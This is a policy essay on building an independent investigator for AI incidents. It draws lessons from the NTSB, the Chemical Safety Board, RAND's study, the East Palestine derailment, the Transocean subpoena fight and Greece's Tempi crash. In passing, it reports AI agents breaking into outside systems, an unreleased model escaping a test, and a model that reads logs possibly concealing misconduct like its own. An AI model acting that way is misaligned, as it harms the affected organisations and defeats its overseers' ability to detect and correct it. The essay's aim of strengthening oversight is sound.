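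### What RAND found at the NTSB

By the late 1990s, many people suspected that the parties had too much influence over the NTSB. In the TWA Flight 800 investigation, one question was whether air conditioning equipment had heated the centre fuel tank and filled it with explosive vapour. Boeing told the board it had no studies on the matter, but it had one. It took three years, a Senate subcommittee chairman, the Government Accountability Office and a freedom of information request to get the study released, according to Salon. Boeing blamed a miscommunication between its commercial and military divisions.

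The board found the answer independently. Hall (2000) told Congress in *Aviation Safety* that the board had leased a Boeing 747, fitted its fuel system with sensors and flown it in temperatures close to those on the day of the accident. The fuel tank got much hotter than expected, mainly because of the air conditioning. The California Institute of Technology and the University of Nevada tested how easily the fuel vapour would ignite. Boeing's study would have been cheaper, but the board could trust its own measurements.

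Jim Hall, the NTSB's chairman, had meanwhile commissioned a $400,000 study of the agency from RAND, a non-profit research organisation. *Safety in the Skies* (2000), by Cynthia Lebow, Liam Sarsfield and three colleagues, combined quantitative and qualitative methods, including a staff survey. It was the most thorough examination of the NTSB in the agency's first 30 years.

In May 1999, Lebow had given Congress interim figures showing that NTSB staff were working 52 hours a week, compared with an industry average of 42, and that 40% of the most experienced said they were doing no training. The study concluded that the board was "nearing the breaking point", according to Aviation Week's *RAND CORP. SAYS NTSB 'IS NEARING THE BREAKING POINT'*. This conclusion deserves some caution, because an agency that pays for a study usually welcomes a finding that it needs more money. But the figures on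 hours and training are fairly concrete.

Lebow and colleagues found that the party system worked well in most circumstances, despite conflicts of interest that could damage an investigation or at least its reputation. Those conflicts matter more when investigators are tired and out of date, because they will find it harder to tell when a manufacturer's engineer is wrong.

RAND wanted the board to keep the parties but rely on them less. It proposed bringing in experts from government laboratories, universities and independent companies as full participants. The board would survey which experts were available and sign agreements with them, so that it wouldn't have to search for a metallurgist after a crash.

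Lebow opposed letting victims' families send experts, arguing that lawyers would rush to sign up clients and that families don't know how planes work. The second argument isn't very strong, since the experts the families hired would know. An AI investigator could reasonably be more willing to accept experts from victims with technical knowledge, such as a software platform that an agent has hacked.

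The NTSB adopted only part of RAND's plan. By January 2007 it had a formal agreement with NASA and worked closely with several military laboratories, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)*. But these laboratories mostly had a supporting role, and academics were still less involved than manufacturers, airlines and unions. The board also opened a training academy in 2003, but used its classrooms less than 10% of the time in fiscal year 2005. The board had 396 staff in 2006, about as many as when RAND studied it.

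Parties can also try to influence the board members directly. After American Airlines Flight 587 crashed in New York in November 2001, the airline and Airbus, the manufacturer, disagreed over whether pilot training or the rudder controls were more to blame. Ellen Engleman Conners, who chaired the board, said both companies had put intense pressure on members. She thought the lobbying had delayed the investigation but not changed its outcome. However, a divided board reordered the causes its staff had proposed, putting more emphasis on the rudder design and less on training.

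The new order matched the report's new recommendations better, which was a respectable reason for the majority to choose it. But the public might still suspect lobbying, as the Congressional Research Service noted. An AI investigator's members should publish a list of every contact they have with a party about an open case.

### The East Palestine derailment

The East Palestine investigation strained the party system more than any other recent case. On the evening of 3 February 2023, an overheated wheel bearing failed on a Norfolk Southern freight train, and 38 cars derailed in the Ohio village. Five were tank cars carrying vinyl chloride, a flammable gas used to make plastic, and fires burned around them.

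Norfolk Southern's contractors feared that the vinyl chloride was polymerising, meaning that its molecules were joining into chains and giving off heat. If this ran out of control, a tank car could explode. The contractors recommended a "vent and burn", in which explosive charges make holes in the tanks so that the liquid drains into a trench and burns. The local fire chief, who was in charge of the response, had 13 minutes to decide. He agreed, and on 6 February the burn sent a huge black cloud over the village.

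The fire chief didn't know that the manufacturer disagreed. Experts from OxyVinyls, which had made the chemical, had told the railway's contractors that they saw no sign of polymerisation, but the contractors didn't pass this on. The temperature readings supported OxyVinyls, because the car that worried the contractors most had been cooling. Investigators later examined the tanks and found no evidence of polymerisation.

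On 25 June 2024 the NTSB concluded that the burn had been unnecessary, and that Norfolk Southern and its contractors had undermined the decision to burn by leaving out the manufacturer's opinion.

Norfolk Southern replied that it had feared a catastrophic explosion and that the burn had prevented one. It pointed out that OxyVinyls' own safety data sheet listed polymerisation as a hazard, and said the manufacturer's people had given conflicting advice. The data sheet makes the initial fear understandable, but it doesn't explain why the fire chief never heard the other view.

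At the same meeting, the board's chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, accused Norfolk Southern of "unprecedented and reprehensible" abuse of the party process. She said the railway had repeatedly delayed or failed to provide information and had produced its own evidence outside that process. She also described a meeting at which its executives made what the board's staff took to be a threat. The railway rejected the criticism and said it had cooperated with the board throughout.

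Two months earlier, Norfolk Southern had agreed to pay $600 million to settle a class action by residents and businesses, and a finding that the burn was needless would harm its reputation further. A signed promise not to use the investigation for other purposes is weak protection against incentives like these.

The board still reached a conclusion that the railway disliked, and Mineta's argument helps explain why. OxyVinyls knew the chemical better than anyone else involved and had its own reasons to show that its product had been stable. If Norfolk Southern had also made the vinyl chloride, the board might have had only one company's account of what the experts knew at the time.

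### Rules for the investigator's own staff

Company influence can also come in through the people an investigator hires.

Existing rules normally bar American federal employees from working on a case involving an employer they left within the past year, unless their agency authorises it. It is a crime for them to work on a case that affects their own finances, with an exemption for up to $15,000 in listed shares. They must also withdraw from a company's cases once they start looking for a job there.

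After leaving, they may never represent anyone before the government on a case they worked on. But they can take a job with the company straight away and advise it privately. Senior bank examiners face tighter rules and must wait a year after leaving the government before working for a bank they recently examined. British civil servants may need permission for a new job for up to two years after leaving, depending on their rank.

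Shares are the hardest problem for an AI investigator. A researcher who leaves a frontier developer may own millions of dollars' worth of its shares. Barring them from that developer's cases isn't enough, because a damning report on a competitor could raise the value of their shares, which gives them a financial interest in every case. Investigators should have to sell all their shares in frontier developers, though they could keep broad index funds. US law lets federal employees postpone the tax on their gains when the government makes them sell, which removes one reason to refuse the job.

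Some former employees hold shares in private companies and can sell only when the company allows it, which gives the company some power over them. Until May 2024, for example, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements that could cost them their vested shares if they criticised the company. It dropped the practice after press reports. People who can't sell their shares should advise on general technical questions rather than investigate.

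A sensible rule would bar new staff from working on their former employer's cases for two years. In a small team, if three of the five specialists had recently come from the same developer, only two could investigate it, so the investigator should recruit from several companies and from universities. It should refuse secondments from frontier developers, and its decision-makers shouldn't be current company executives, as some members of the US Cyber Safety Review Board were.

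The bank examiners' rule is a good model for restricting the jobs investigators take after they leave. An investigator who worked on a developer's case should have to wait a year after leaving before joining that developer. A ban on joining any developer would be safer, but there are so few developers that the ban could leave specialists without work in their own field, and many would never apply to be investigators.

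### Getting help from AI developers

An AI investigator will depend on companies even more than the NTSB does. The NTSB could lease another Boeing 747, but only the developer may have a copy of the model that caused an AI incident. In the Hugging Face case, the outside investigators never got access to the model behind most of the agents.

An AI case may also lack parties with opposing interests. Hugging Face could have challenged OpenAI's account of what happened on Hugging Face's computers, but nobody outside OpenAI could have contradicted its description of how it trained the agents. Other developers have the expertise to question that description, but they compete with OpenAI. The NTSB's rules allow it to show one party's confidential information to the others, and an AI investigator that did the same could reveal valuable training methods to rivals. It would be better to invite the developer,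 the business using the model, the victim and the cloud provider as parties, and to ask rivals only general questions.

#### Supervised reruns

When a developer runs its own model for the investigator, the investigator should choose the tests, watch them and keep complete records. The NTSB has the equivalent power, since it alone decides when and how anyone tests the evidence.

The investigator also has to check that it is testing the right model. Soon after an incident, it should obtain a cryptographic hash of the model's weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. Computing the hash again before each test would reveal a substitution, provided the investigator controls the computer that calculates it. The investigator can also give the model inputs from the incident's logs. With random variation turned off, the model's answers should nearly match the recorded ones.

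The agreement must allow enough runs, because a model may misbehave only occasionally. If the runs are independent, the calculation is simple:

*chance of seeing the behaviour at least once = 1 − (1 − rate per run)^number of runs*

| How often the model misbehaves | 50 runs | 300 runs | 3,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 run in 10 | 99% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1 run in 100 | 39% | 95% | Almost 100% |
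| 1 run in 1,000 | 5% | 26% | 95% |

If a fault occurs once in a hundred runs, a developer that allows 50 runs could truthfully report that nobody reproduced it. The same fault would occur about 10,000 times in a million customer sessions.

#### A second laboratory

The investigator could repeat the most important tests at a national AI testing institute that had no part in the case, or at a secure university or government computing centre. RAND's advice to sign agreements in advance applies here too, because a site that has never handled a frontier model will need months to prepare.

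Developers will object that moving the weights makes them easier to steal. This is a serious concern because a thief could use a stolen model without its safeguards. The investigator should therefore move the weights only when a conclusion depends on a test it can't otherwise trust, and should delete its copy afterwards. In many cases, the logs and supervised reruns will be enough.

#### Reading the logs with somebody's model

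The investigator will often need AI to read the records of an incident. METR's team used an OpenAI model that had taken part in the activity the team was investigating. Such a model might overlook misconduct that resembles its own, or conceal it.

Using a rival's model avoids that problem but could expose the developer's secrets to the rival. The investigator can instead run an openly available model on its own computers, though such a model may be less capable. Where the logs aren't sensitive, the investigator should have models from two developers read them separately and a person review any disagreements.

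People should also check a random sample of the messages that the models marked irrelevant. If they read 300 and find nothing important, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the messages marked irrelevant are important. Among a million such messages, that could still mean almost 10,000 mistakes, so the investigator should take bigger samples from the crucial hours.

#### Access agreed before the incident

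Developers and the investigator should agree on how to share data and give access to models before an incident happens. The law should require each frontier developer to name a coordinator with authority to release data, to describe what its logs contain, and to keep a tested procedure for giving outsiders access to its models. A yearly drill with an invented incident would show whether the procedure works, and might have helped METR's team get better data sooner.

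The agreement should also cover urgent repairs. A developer must be free to fix a dangerous model immediately, but it should first save the version that caused the incident. The NTSB requires a party to announce a safety change before making it. This rule is a useful starting point, though an AI developer might have only minutes to give notice.

#### Declaring the help in the report

Every report should list what companies provided, including staff time, data, computing credits, software and travel, and estimate its value. It should also state which tests the developer's employees ran, which models read the logs and which conclusions rest on company evidence that nobody else could check. The investigator should pay the normal price for computing where it can, because free credits look like a favour even if they don't influence the investigation.

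The list should also include refusals and delays. Homendy made her complaints about Norfolk Southern at the end of the investigation, after 16 months in which the public had heard little about them. Every three months while a case is open, an AI investigator could publish the dates of its requests and of the company's answers. Any stalling would then be public, and a developer with good reasons for a delay could explain them.

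## Getting evidence and publishing findings without anyone's permission

An investigator with a full budget and secure leaders still depends on others if it can only request documents, or if it needs permission to publish. Publishing a list of unanswered requests may embarrass a company, but it doesn't produce the evidence. The law has to give the investigator powers for every stage of a case, starting with the right to be told that an incident has happened.

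### Hearing about the incident and choosing the case

The CSB worked for 22 years without the accident-reporting rule that Congress had ordered in 1990. It relied on news reports and calls to the National Response Center, a federal hotline for spills. Government auditors pressed it in 2004 and 2008 to write the rule. In 2009 the board asked the public for comments, then dropped the matter.

Air Alliance Houston, a clean air group, and other campaigners sued in December 2017, saying that the missing reports deprived them of information about dangers near people's homes. In *Air Alliance Houston v. CSB*, the board argued that it had little money and more urgent work, and that it learned of serious accidents anyway. Judge Amit Mehta ruled against it in February 2019. He held that the board had no choice, because under the statute it "shall" establish reporting requirements, and that scarce resources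 could not excuse a delay of almost three decades. He added that the board could ask Congress to repeal the duty if it thought the duty pointless.

The rule that followed, the Chemical Safety Board's *Accidental Release Reporting* (2020), has helped the public as well as the board. The board now publishes a database of every accident reported since 23 March 2020 and updates it quarterly, so outsiders can see which accidents it did not investigate.

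An investigator of AI incidents would need such a reporting rule from its first day, because an agent's quiet break-in doesn't make the news the way a refinery explosion does. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from July 2026, would require developers to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security. But it would leave the department's cybersecurity agency to define which companies, models and incidents are covered, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). That risks repeating the CSB's history. The statute should include a workable definition that the agency can refine later.

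Once the investigator knows about an incident, it has to decide whether to take the case. The Chemical Safety Board's *Legislative Authority*, the text of its statute, requires it to investigate when a release kills or seriously injures a member of the public, or could have caused a number of deaths. The board has never had enough staff to do this. It seems better to let ministers, legislators and victims request an investigation, but leave the decision to the investigator and make it publish its reasons if it refuses. A minister who could forbid cases, or order enough of them to take up all the investigator's time, would control it without changing its budget.

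### Saving the records of an AI incident

Companies delete logs on a schedule, so evidence can be lost even when no one tries to hide it. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic normally kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days, or up to two years if it detected a violation of its policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers choose to have nothing stored. Services Australia heard about its breach 83 days after it happened. OpenAI still had the records because the agent was its own, but if the agent had been a customer's, logs kept for only 30 days would already have been deleted.

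The table sets out what a developer should keep. It mostly follows the recommendations of Ezell and colleagues, with the model's weights added.

| Record | What to keep | What it can help to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Standing instructions, user prompts, web pages and other outside content, reasoning traces, actions and timestamps, for every component of the agent | Whether the agent misread its task or somebody hijacked it |
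| Model | Exact version, weights, and settings such as random seeds | Whether the behaviour recurs in a rerun |
| Development history | Changes to training data, feedback, training methods and surrounding software | Whether a recent update introduced the fault |
| Tools | Version, permissions, how the agent got access, its calls, any errors, and the tool's state before and after | Whether the agent had more access than it needed |

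Keeping all logs forever would be expensive and bad for privacy, since they contain what customers typed. Ezell and colleagues propose a default retention period that developers extend when somebody needs to investigate, with longer periods for riskier uses, such as agents that can spend a user's money. They would include only redacted logs in the first incident report and give investigators the complete logs on request. A bill could also require developers to preserve all relevant records as soon as they have reason to suspect an incident, without waiting for the investigator to ask.

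The House bill would help secure evidence by making companies preserve forensic records, including weights and telemetry (automatic measurements of what a system is doing) (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Violations could cost up to $2 million a day, a stronger deterrent than the $1 million cap in Illinois. The bill would generally cover systems built with more than $100 million worth of computing power, and companies earning at least $500 million a year from them.

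It has two gaps from an investigator's point of view. The records would be for a department that could also order the company to shut its model down, so a separate investigator would need its own right to them. Some of the evidence is also held outside the company. A user may have the only record of which permissions they gave an agent, and a cloud provider or the hacked organisation may have the best record of what the agent did. The investigator should be able to order any of them to save their records too.

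### Entering premises and enforcing subpoenas

The CSB's staff can enter any property where a serious release has occurred, after showing their credentials and a written notice. They can then inspect records and controls and take samples. These powers suit a factory accident, where most of the evidence is at the site. In an AI case, the victim may be in Canberra, the engineers in San Francisco and the logs in a data centre in Iowa. An AI investigator's right of entry should therefore apply wherever the relevant machines and records are, including at a cloud provider.

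An investigator needs subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for documents or testimony, to get evidence it can't find on the premises. A company resisting a subpoena can argue that the investigator has no right to investigate at all.

#### Transocean's challenge

After the explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in April 2010, the CSB sent five subpoenas to Transocean, the rig's owner, asking for documents from the company's internal investigation, among other things. Transocean complied only in part and fought the rest in court.

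Its first main argument was that the CSB can investigate releases into the air only from a "stationary source", and the rig was a vessel whose thrusters ran constantly. Its second was that the statute denies the board any authority over "marine oil spills, which the National Transportation Safety Board" may investigate.

The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, ruled for the board two to one in September 2014. Reavley (2014), in *United States of America v. Transocean Deepwater Drilling, Incorporated*, wrote for the majority that the rig's status in maritime law didn't matter, because the Clean Air Act has its own definition of a stationary source, which includes "stationary activities" that emit substances. The rig's thrusters held it in place over a well, and 5,000 feet of drill pipe connected it to the seabed.

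On the second argument, Reavley reasoned that the board was investigating the gas and the explosion rather than the oil that spilled afterwards. In ordinary grammar, the comma before "which" in the ban implies that the CSB may investigate no marine oil spills at all. The majority read "which" as "that", partly because the same paragraph uses the word that way twice, and so concluded that the ban covered only spills the NTSB could investigate. The NTSB couldn't investigate this one under the provision Transocean relied on, because the rig had been drilling, not transporting anything.

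Judge Edith Jones dissented, arguing that a rig holding its position is no more stationary than a hovering helicopter. Her reading of "stationary" is at least as natural as the majority's. That should worry anyone drafting a bill, because the investigation of 11 deaths depended on how three judges read a definition that Congress had written with factories in mind.

The delay hurt the investigation more than Transocean's legal argument did. In *United States of America v. Transocean Deepwater Drilling, Incorporated* (2013), an earlier order in the same case, the Fifth Circuit noted that the company had by then resisted the subpoenas for about 31 months, 21 of them in litigation. Transocean claimed no privacy interest in the documents, many of which were already public. The judges refused to let the company withhold them during its appeal, because the CSB might otherwise miss the chance to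 prevent a similar accident. The CSB published the last volumes of its report in April 2016, six years after the explosion.

#### The near miss at Torrance

A second oil company, ExxonMobil, disputed what the board could ask about. In February 2015 an explosion at its refinery in Torrance, California, threw a 40-ton piece of debris about 100 feet. The debris landed within five feet of a tank of modified hydrofluoric acid, which is highly corrosive and toxic, but the tank did not rupture. The CSB sought information about the acid as well as the explosion, and ExxonMobil objected that no acid had escaped.

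The company mostly cooperated. According to FindLaw's *United States of America v. Exxon Mobil Corporation*, it produced 65 witnesses and almost 137,000 pages, and refused 56 of the board's 380 requests. A district judge enforced about half of the refused requests. The board appealed over five that concerned the acid, and in December 2019 the appeals court ruled that the tanks were among the "circumstances" of the explosion, which the board may investigate separately from the explosion's cause. By then the board's report had been out for more than two years.

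The judges added in a footnote that the board can study a purely potential release but has no subpoena power for such studies. The same limit would severely weaken an AI investigator, since many of the cases most worth learning from will be near misses.

Developers could make arguments like Transocean's. For example, a law covering "deployed" systems might not cover an unreleased model that escapes from a test, as happened in the Hugging Face case. The statute should cover any model that a developer trains, tests or runs, and should give the investigator full powers over near misses. A company should have to hand over records while it challenges a subpoena. If it wins, a court can order their return, as the Fifth Circuit pointed out. The investigator also needs the right to go to court with its own lawyers, because a justice department might not want to sue on its behalf, especially when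 the records belong to another ministry.

### Protecting what witnesses say

An investigator can compel an engineer to attend an interview, but must rely on them to volunteer information that nobody thought to ask about. Witnesses are more likely to volunteer it if they know how their statements will be used.

Canada's Transportation Safety Board generally may not disclose what a witness told it, and nobody can use the statement against that witness in legal proceedings, except in prosecutions for offences such as perjury. British judges have more discretion and can order disclosure if the benefit to justice outweighs the harm to future investigations. Witness statements have less protection in American transport cases, where the National Transportation Safety Board often publishes interview transcripts with its other evidence.

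A British case shows how judges can decide which of an investigator's records the police may have. In August 2015 a vintage jet crashed onto a road during the Shoreham airshow, killing 11 men. The police asked the High Court for material from the air accident investigators, including the pilot's statements and film from cockpit cameras. The court released the film but withheld the statements. The law had obliged the pilot to answer the investigators' questions, so giving his answers to the police would have been unfair and could have made future witnesses less willing to speak openly.

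The film would have existed without an inquiry, but the statements were made only because there was one. That distinction would work well for AI. Prosecutors and victims should be able to get logs, prompts and weights through the ordinary courts, while what an engineer tells the investigator should stay with the investigator. The law should also override any confidentiality agreement the engineer has signed with the company, and forbid the company from punishing them for talking.

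### When the police want the same evidence

The U.S. Code gives most NTSB investigations priority over those of other federal agencies. Those agencies may take part in the board's investigations but not in its decision on probable cause. The board's rules, which FindLaw reproduces, also give it the first right of access to wreckage. If the attorney general, after consulting the board's chair, finds signs of an intentional crime, priority passes to the FBI.

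The CSB has no such priority, only a duty to coordinate with other agencies. In April 2013 a fertiliser depot exploded in West, Texas, killing 15 people. Federal firearms and explosives agents and the state fire marshal controlled the site as a possible crime scene. The CSB's chair complained that they had kept his investigators out for weeks and that their work had irreversibly altered the site.

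AI incidents that involve hacking will look like crimes from the start, so the police will usually be involved. The NTSB's test would still leave most of the 2026 cases with the investigator, because no human seems to have intended the break-ins. Conflicts over digital evidence are also easier to settle than conflicts over a physical part such as a valve, because the police and the investigator can each have a verified copy of a log. They are more likely to clash over interviews, since a witness who has just met a prosecutor will say very little. The law should let the investigator interview witnesses first unless there are signs of intent.

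### Who sees the draft, and who can stop it

Under the Chemical Safety Board's statute, no federal agency or court may review the board's reports, and no official may require the board to submit a report for approval before sending it to Congress. Publication rules for other inquiries vary a good deal.

| Inquiry | Who outside sees the draft | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| NTSB, domestic cases | Usually nobody, though parties see the factual material | The board's members |
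| Canada's TSB | Ministers and others with a direct interest, in confidence | The board |
| Britain's MAIB | Those whose reputation it may harm | The chief inspector |
| Ship accident under the IMO's code | Other countries with a substantial interest, if they ask | Usually the flag state |
| British inquiry under the Inquiries Act 2005 | Those it criticises, who normally get a warning | The minister, unless the chair takes over the task |

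Control over publication matters more than who sees the draft. A flag state that dislikes a report can delay publishing it, and a government that commissions its own inquiry can withhold the report, as Australia has done with the full review of the Medicare breach.

Companies rarely have a formal veto, but they can delay a report with objections, so their comments need a deadline. Prosecutors may ask an investigator to wait until a trial is over, because a report could influence the jury. That is sometimes reasonable, but a court should decide whether to allow the delay and limit it to a fixed period, and the investigator should issue urgent recommendations regardless. An AI bill could also require the investigator to publish the draft if there is no final report within, say, 18 months. This would remove the incentive to stall, but some drafts would be published with embarrassing mistakes.

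### Keeping the report out of court

American law bars the use of any part of an NTSB accident report as evidence in lawsuits for damages (U.S. Code, section 1154), and the CSB's conclusions have the same protection. If a finding of probable cause could decide who pays large damages, the companies' lawyers would fight over every draft and the investigators would spend their time testifying. The NTSB's rules on testimony, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), are meant to keep the board impartial and to stop litigants from using public money for their own purposes.

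Victims can fairly object that this takes away the best evidence they will ever have, because a bereaved family, unlike the company, can't hire 30 engineers for a year.

The usual reply is that only the analysis is barred from court. The NTSB's rule covers the report containing the board's determinations, so a jury can still see the investigators' separate factual reports. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, CSB employees may, with approval, testify about what they saw themselves if nobody else can reasonably provide that information, but they may not use the report. The family's own expert can use the facts to reach the same conclusion.

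This reply works well for a plane crash but less well for AI. An expert can examine a photograph of a broken bolt, but can't repeat a test on a model that only the developer has. The bill should therefore treat the investigator's test results, including the inputs, the number of runs and the model's answers, as facts and let courts see them.

Barring reports from court may not be necessary. In *Rogers v Hoyle* (2014), England's Court of Appeal let the family of a passenger killed in a vintage biplane crash use the air accident investigators' report as evidence. The judges were not persuaded that this would seriously harm future investigations, and British air investigators have continued to publish reports. British law still keeps most ship accident reports out of cases about blame. If a legislature has to choose, protecting witness statements matters more than protecting the report.

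### Making others answer

The head of the EPA and the labor secretary each have 180 days to answer a CSB recommendation in writing. They must say whether they will act on it, and give reasons if they refuse any part of it or won't follow the board's timetable. The transportation secretary has a similar duty to answer NTSB recommendations within 90 days. Neither duty extends to companies, although many do reply. Britain's shipping rules give anyone who receives an MAIB recommendation 30 days to set out a plan or explain why there won't be one.

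A duty to answer can't force anybody to act, as the CSB learned from OSHA over combustible dust, but it does make somebody sign the refusal. For AI, a 180-day deadline is too long, because the developer may have replaced the model by then. Thirty days for developers and 90 for government departments would be tight but workable. The investigator should publish every reply and list anyone who hasn't replied.

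### Secrets

An investigator can have all these powers and still produce a report that nobody is allowed to read.

Trade secrets are the easier problem. The Chemical Safety Board's statute makes records public unless a company satisfies the board that disclosure would probably cause substantial harm to its competitive position. A company can't use this exception to keep data on what its plant released secret, and the exception doesn't authorize the board to withhold anything from Congress. An AI law could copy this almost word for word. What a model did to outsiders would always be public, like the release data, while details of how the developer trained it could stay confidential if the report makes sense without them.

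Some technical details are dangerous to publish, such as the exact method an agent used to break into a common program. Security researchers often give the software's maker about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. An investigator could similarly leave such details out of its report and set a date for publishing them.

National security is harder because the government that decides what is secret may also be the one at fault. The US executive order on classification forbids officials to classify information to hide a mistake or avoid embarrassment, but the officials judge their own compliance. The government can also stop an inquiry at the start by denying investigators security clearances. In 2006 President Bush did this to the Justice Department's ethics office, which had to drop its investigation into lawyers who had approved a secret surveillance programme. An AI investigator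 should have a core of staff with clearances before any case begins, and the law should require the government to tell the legislature if it denies or withdraws a clearance.

The best way to handle secret evidence in the report is to write two documents, a public report and a secret annex. The inquiry into the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing, which killed 22 people, did roughly this. Its chairman, Sir John Saunders, heard evidence from the Security Service, MI5, in private. In March 2023 he published a volume concluding that MI5 had missed a significant opportunity to act. It left out the secret details, so the victims' families couldn't fully check his reasoning.

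This split works only if the government can't move whatever it likes into the annex. An AI bill should give the government 30 days to request cuts, with a written reason for each. An outside reviewer, perhaps a retired judge with a clearance, would then compare the two versions. The public report would mark every cut and list the department that requested it and the reviewer's opinion on whether it was justified. The annex would go to the legislature's intelligence committees.

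In many countries the reviewer could have the final decision on cuts. In the United States that might not survive a legal challenge, because the Supreme Court has said that the president's control over classified information comes from the Constitution. An American reviewer may only be able to state publicly that a cut has no good security reason behind it. A president could ignore that statement, but newspapers and the intelligence committees would know which cut to ask about.

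## Checking whether an investigator is still independent

An investigator can keep all its legal powers and still become too underfunded or too cautious to use them. Its formal independence, meaning what the law provides, is easy to look up, but its actual independence, meaning what it can do in practice, is much harder to judge from outside. A few figures tend to change when an investigator weakens, though, and a legislature can demand them every year.

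### Eight figures to publish every year

| Figure | What a bad change may mean | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Budget after inflation, per open case | The government is starving the investigator | Taking fewer cases improves it |
| Share of posts and board seats vacant | Nobody is filling them, or nobody wants them | Abolishing posts hides vacancies |
| Share of qualifying accidents investigated | The investigator avoids expensive or awkward cases | It depends on what "qualifies" and who reports |
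| Median time from accident to final report | Too few staff, or somebody is stalling | Finishing old cases makes it worse |
| Cases dropped without a report | Pressure or lack of money | Some cases have little to teach |
| Share of recommendations addressed to government | The investigator is sparing the people who fund it | It varies with the year's accidents |
| Share of recommendations accepted within two years | Nobody listens to the investigator | Easy recommendations get accepted |
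| Staff leaving for the industry | Investigators may be going easy on future employers | Industry usually pays more, even when nothing is wrong |

These figures are more useful together. If the acceptance rate rises while recommendations to government dwindle, the investigator may have stopped asking for anything difficult. Average time to report can also mislead on its own, because it counts only finished cases. When the CSB cleared its backlog of overdue investigations, each old report raised the average, although the board was improving. An investigator should therefore also publish the age of its open cases, which would reveal reports that never appear. Missing reports are a problem even in aviation, where safety advocates complain that national agencies publish too few crash reports, according to Claims Journal's *Publication of Air Crash Probes Falls Short, Safety Advocates Say* (2026).

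For AI, the hardest figure to calculate is the share of incidents investigated, because nobody has a full list of incidents. A method that biologists use to count fish can help. It compares the incidents that developers report with those that victims and security researchers report separately:

*estimated total = developers' reports × outsiders' reports ÷ incidents on both lists*

If developers report 40 incidents, outsiders report 20 and 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is 80. The two lists contain 50 different incidents, so about 30 are missing from both. The true number is probably higher, since both groups tend to report the spectacular incidents and miss the quiet ones.

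### Greece: an investigator that started a year late

On the night of 28 February 2023, a passenger train and a freight train collided head-on near Tempi in central Greece, killing 57 people. A station master had sent the passenger train onto the wrong track. Greece had passed a law creating an air and rail accident investigator, EODASAAM, the month before. EU law had required an independent rail investigator since 2004, but Greece had gone the previous decade without a working one.

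The new body's board took office in September 2023. It appointed its first rail investigators and opened the Tempi case on 15 March 2024, more than a year after the crash, according to EODASAAM's *Head-on collision between a passenger train and a freight train in Tempi* (2025). The initial team was one Greek engineer and two specialists lent by the European Union Agency for Railways. A second Greek engineer joined that October, and universities and laboratories in four other countries helped investigate the fire. The report's section on resources gives no budget, so a reader can't calculate the first figure in the table.

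By the time the team started, much of the evidence was gone. Nobody had mapped the crash site properly. Chemical sampling took place 29 days after the crash, and only because the victims' families demanded it. The team could use the court's files, but the judicial inquiry had collected evidence about legal compliance, a narrower question than why the crash happened. Organisations generally took two to four months to hand over documents, and some never did. The investigators tried for months to interview the station master, without success.

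The government may have caused some of the loss. Xinhua's *Greek former deputy minister referred to Special Court over 2023 train crash* (2026) reported that in September 2026 a judicial council sent Christos Triantopoulos, a former deputy minister for civil protection, to a special court on a misdemeanour charge of breach of duty. The case concerns the alleged alteration of the site and removal of material from it. Four other officials face the same charge. Triantopoulos denies the charge and says he will contest it. Whatever the court decides, a working investigator would have had its own people at the site and its own record of what was there.

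#### How the report scores

EODASAAM published its report on 27 February 2025, 730 days after the crash and 349 days after it opened the case. The EU directive sets a target of 12 months from the accident. The count should always start from the accident, because otherwise an investigator can improve its record by opening cases late.

The report does well on willingness to criticise government. It traced the station master's mistake to poor training, a confusing control panel, failing equipment and an overloaded shift, and traced those problems to a railway that had never recovered from the financial crisis. At the press conference, the authority blamed the state's decision to abandon the railway, according to The Press Project. The report made one urgent recommendation and 17 others. Of the seven organisations that received the main recommendations, six were Greek or EU public bodies, including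 two ministries.

One of the six was the EU railway agency, which had supplied half of the final team. The agency had certified the train operator and audited the Greek safety regulator before the crash, so its specialists were partly reviewing their own employer. Team members declared their interests, and the report criticised the agency for letting known problems drag on. But it was also rather lenient, attributing the agency's slow review of Greek operating rules mainly to a lack of resources. Somebody from outside the agency should have written that part, even though the explanation may well be true.

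#### The dispute over the fire

A huge fireball followed the collision. The Press Project reported that five to seven people survived the impact but died in the fire. EODASAAM found no sign that the trains' own equipment had caused the fireball. It said that the evidence was no longer sufficient to determine the cause, but that simulations and expert reports indicated "the possible presence of a hitherto unknown fuel". The phrase was highly contentious because many Greeks already suspected that the freight train had carried an undeclared cargo. To Vima reported that Bart Accou, one of the investigators, went a little further and said the declared cargo could not account for the fireball.

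Within three weeks, Protothema's *Tempi, two years after the tragedy* (2025) argued that the freight train's unburned cab disproved the theory, and accused the report of launching a conspiracy theory. Others blamed the silicone oil that cools the locomotives' transformers. The unburned cab is useful evidence of where the fire didn't reach, but it doesn't by itself identify what burned.

The argument continued more than three years after the crash. Katsaros (2026) reports in *Δίκη για τα Τέμπη* that the criminal trial of 36 people is under way in Larissa, and that in July 2026 relatives protested that the indictment included no charges over the fire. iefimerida's *Δυστύχημα Τεμπών* (2026) reports that the exhumations and laboratory tests some families had requested were going ahead in October.

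The investigators were right to admit that they didn't know. They might have caused less trouble if they had set out each theory with the evidence for and against it, since a summary that mentions only an unknown fuel sounds like an accusation. An AI investigator will face the same problem whenever a developer has deleted the logs, because people will assume whatever explanation fits what they already believe.

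#### Everyone had been told

The warning sign in Greece was clear, since none of its serious rail accidents was independently investigated. The EU railway agency reported the lack of a working investigator in January 2020. The European Commission asked Greece about it in April 2021, and Greece replied that it planned to change the law. The law came 21 months later, and the first rail investigator 14 months after that. The Commission's only formal option was an infringement case, which is slow, and it didn't open one. Annual figures are therefore of little use unless a bad one triggers a response. A bill could, for example, require a legislative hearing within 60 days if the investigator has no chief or more than a quarter of its posts are vacant.

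### Australia: losing cases a few at a time

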